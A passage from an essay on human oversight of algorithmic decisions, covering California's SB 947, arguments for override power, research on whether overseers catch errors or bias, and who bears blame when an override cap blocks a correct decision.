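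Under the text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

This rule protects a reviewer's power to reject the system's case for firing someone, but it would not stop an employer from forbidding managers to fire anyone the system had not flagged. The employer could not ban a reviewer's rejections, and a limit on their number would be unlawful as soon as it made the employer act on output that the reviewer had found to be wrong.

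The check may be weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer can corroborate the output with the data that produced it, as well as with evaluations, personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. For example, software might flag a warehouse worker as slow because a faulty scanner missed a third of her parcels. A reviewer who looks up the scanner records will find the same low count and may take it as confirmation. A supervisor who watched her work would be a better source.

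Employers must also tell workers that they relied primarily on such a system and that a person corroborated its output. Workers can request a description of their own data. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which might matter little to a large company, but a court can also award damages.

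### Reasons to guarantee an override

Besides accuracy, accountability is a reason to give someone the final say. A person who can change a decision can answer for it. Someone refused a loan can ask that person for reasons, but a loan officer who couldn't override the software can offer little explanation.

A person can also listen to an applicant, who might explain that her income was low last year because she was caring for her father. If the officer believes her but can't act on it, her explanation has no effect on the decision. The GDPR's rights to give a point of view and to contest a decision would mean little if nobody who heard the applicant could change the outcome.

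People may also notice things the system's designers did not anticipate, as the call screeners did when they caught faulty scores. No list of permitted exceptions can cover every such case.

These are good reasons for someone to have the power to change a decision, but weaker reasons for giving it to the first person who handles every case. A reviewer can hear an applicant on appeal, and a manager can answer for a cap they chose. But an appeal is a poor substitute when the decision can't wait or its effects can't be undone. A defendant who wins a review after three weeks in jail can't get that time back, and may have lost his job. The case for allowing an override at the moment of decision is strongest in these situations, even if it reduces accuracy somewhat on average.

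### Whether people can do the job

All these arguments assume that the person with the power to override can use it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the intended oversight. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

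Green wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans, before the public and its representatives approve the system. He does not propose taking power away from the overseer, but the same test could apply to a limit on overrides. The agency would have to show that its own staff's overrides do more harm than good, and that the limit blocks the harmful ones.

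The hotline staff show that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, but they had a separate source of records and experience of working without a tool. Many of the people who will hold the powers in Article 14 may have neither.

Fairness is a harder test, because the overseers may share the AI's bias. In an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. The professionals received recommendations from an AI programmed to be either fair or biased.

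The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that people followed the fair and the biased AI equally often. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. In an earlier summary, the Lab (2024) emphasized instead that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both findings can be true if people rarely followed either AI.

An invented example shows what this could mean for a limit on overriding the AI. A company has 100 posts to fill, and one man and one woman, equally qualified, apply for each. A biased AI recommends the man for 70 posts, and a fair AI recommends the man for 50. With either AI, managers accept 80% of the recommendations to hire a man and 70% of those to hire a woman.

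| AI | Men recommended | Recommendations accepted | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 70 | 77% | 65 |
| Fair | 50 | 75% | 55 |

The managers accept almost the same share of recommendations from the biased AI as from the fair one. Their overrides partly correct the biased AI's skew towards men but also skew the fair AI's even split. Banning overrides would make hiring fairer with the fair AI and less fair with the biased one. A company would have to test the AI for bias before deciding whether to ban them, because it could learn almost nothing from the managers' acceptance rate.

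### Who is responsible when a limit blocks the right decision

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

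One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts blamed the operators. A light on their control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators had formal authority over the reactor, but the panel misled them about its state.

Full control over an AI can put people in the same position. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case and no access to the underlying records can overrule any recommendation but will probably catch few errors. When a missed error causes a scandal, the employer can point out that a person approved the recommendation.

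A limit makes the mismatch between control and blame easier to see. Suppose the loan officer notices that the applicant with a score of 540 has been confused with someone else and tries to approve her, but the software blocks the approval. Responsibility should rest mainly with the bank, because the error stands only as a result of the 20-point cap it chose. If the software supplier built in the cap without telling the bank, much of the responsibility should shift to the supplier. The officer should bear some only if she had a practical way to request an exception and didn't use it.

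The AI Act puts its duties on suppliers and on organisations that use AI, the GDPR on whoever controls the processing, and California's law on employers. Placing the duties there does not stop an employer from disciplining the member of staff whose name is on the file.

The bank could reply that its cap prevents more errors than it causes. In the override calculation at the start, a cap of 50 overrides prevented 105 wrong overrides and blocked 45 correct ones. That justifies the rule as a whole, but each of the 45 people suffers an error that someone had been ready to correct, which is a form of counterfactual harm. An organisation that benefits from 60 fewer errors should be able to correct those 45 decisions, or compensate the people affected, once the errors come to light.

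Identifying the people who could sue requires a record of every blocked override, which gives organisations a motive not to keep one. Without that record, a loan officer whose override was blocked has no proof that she tried to approve the application, and the file would show her name beside a refusal.
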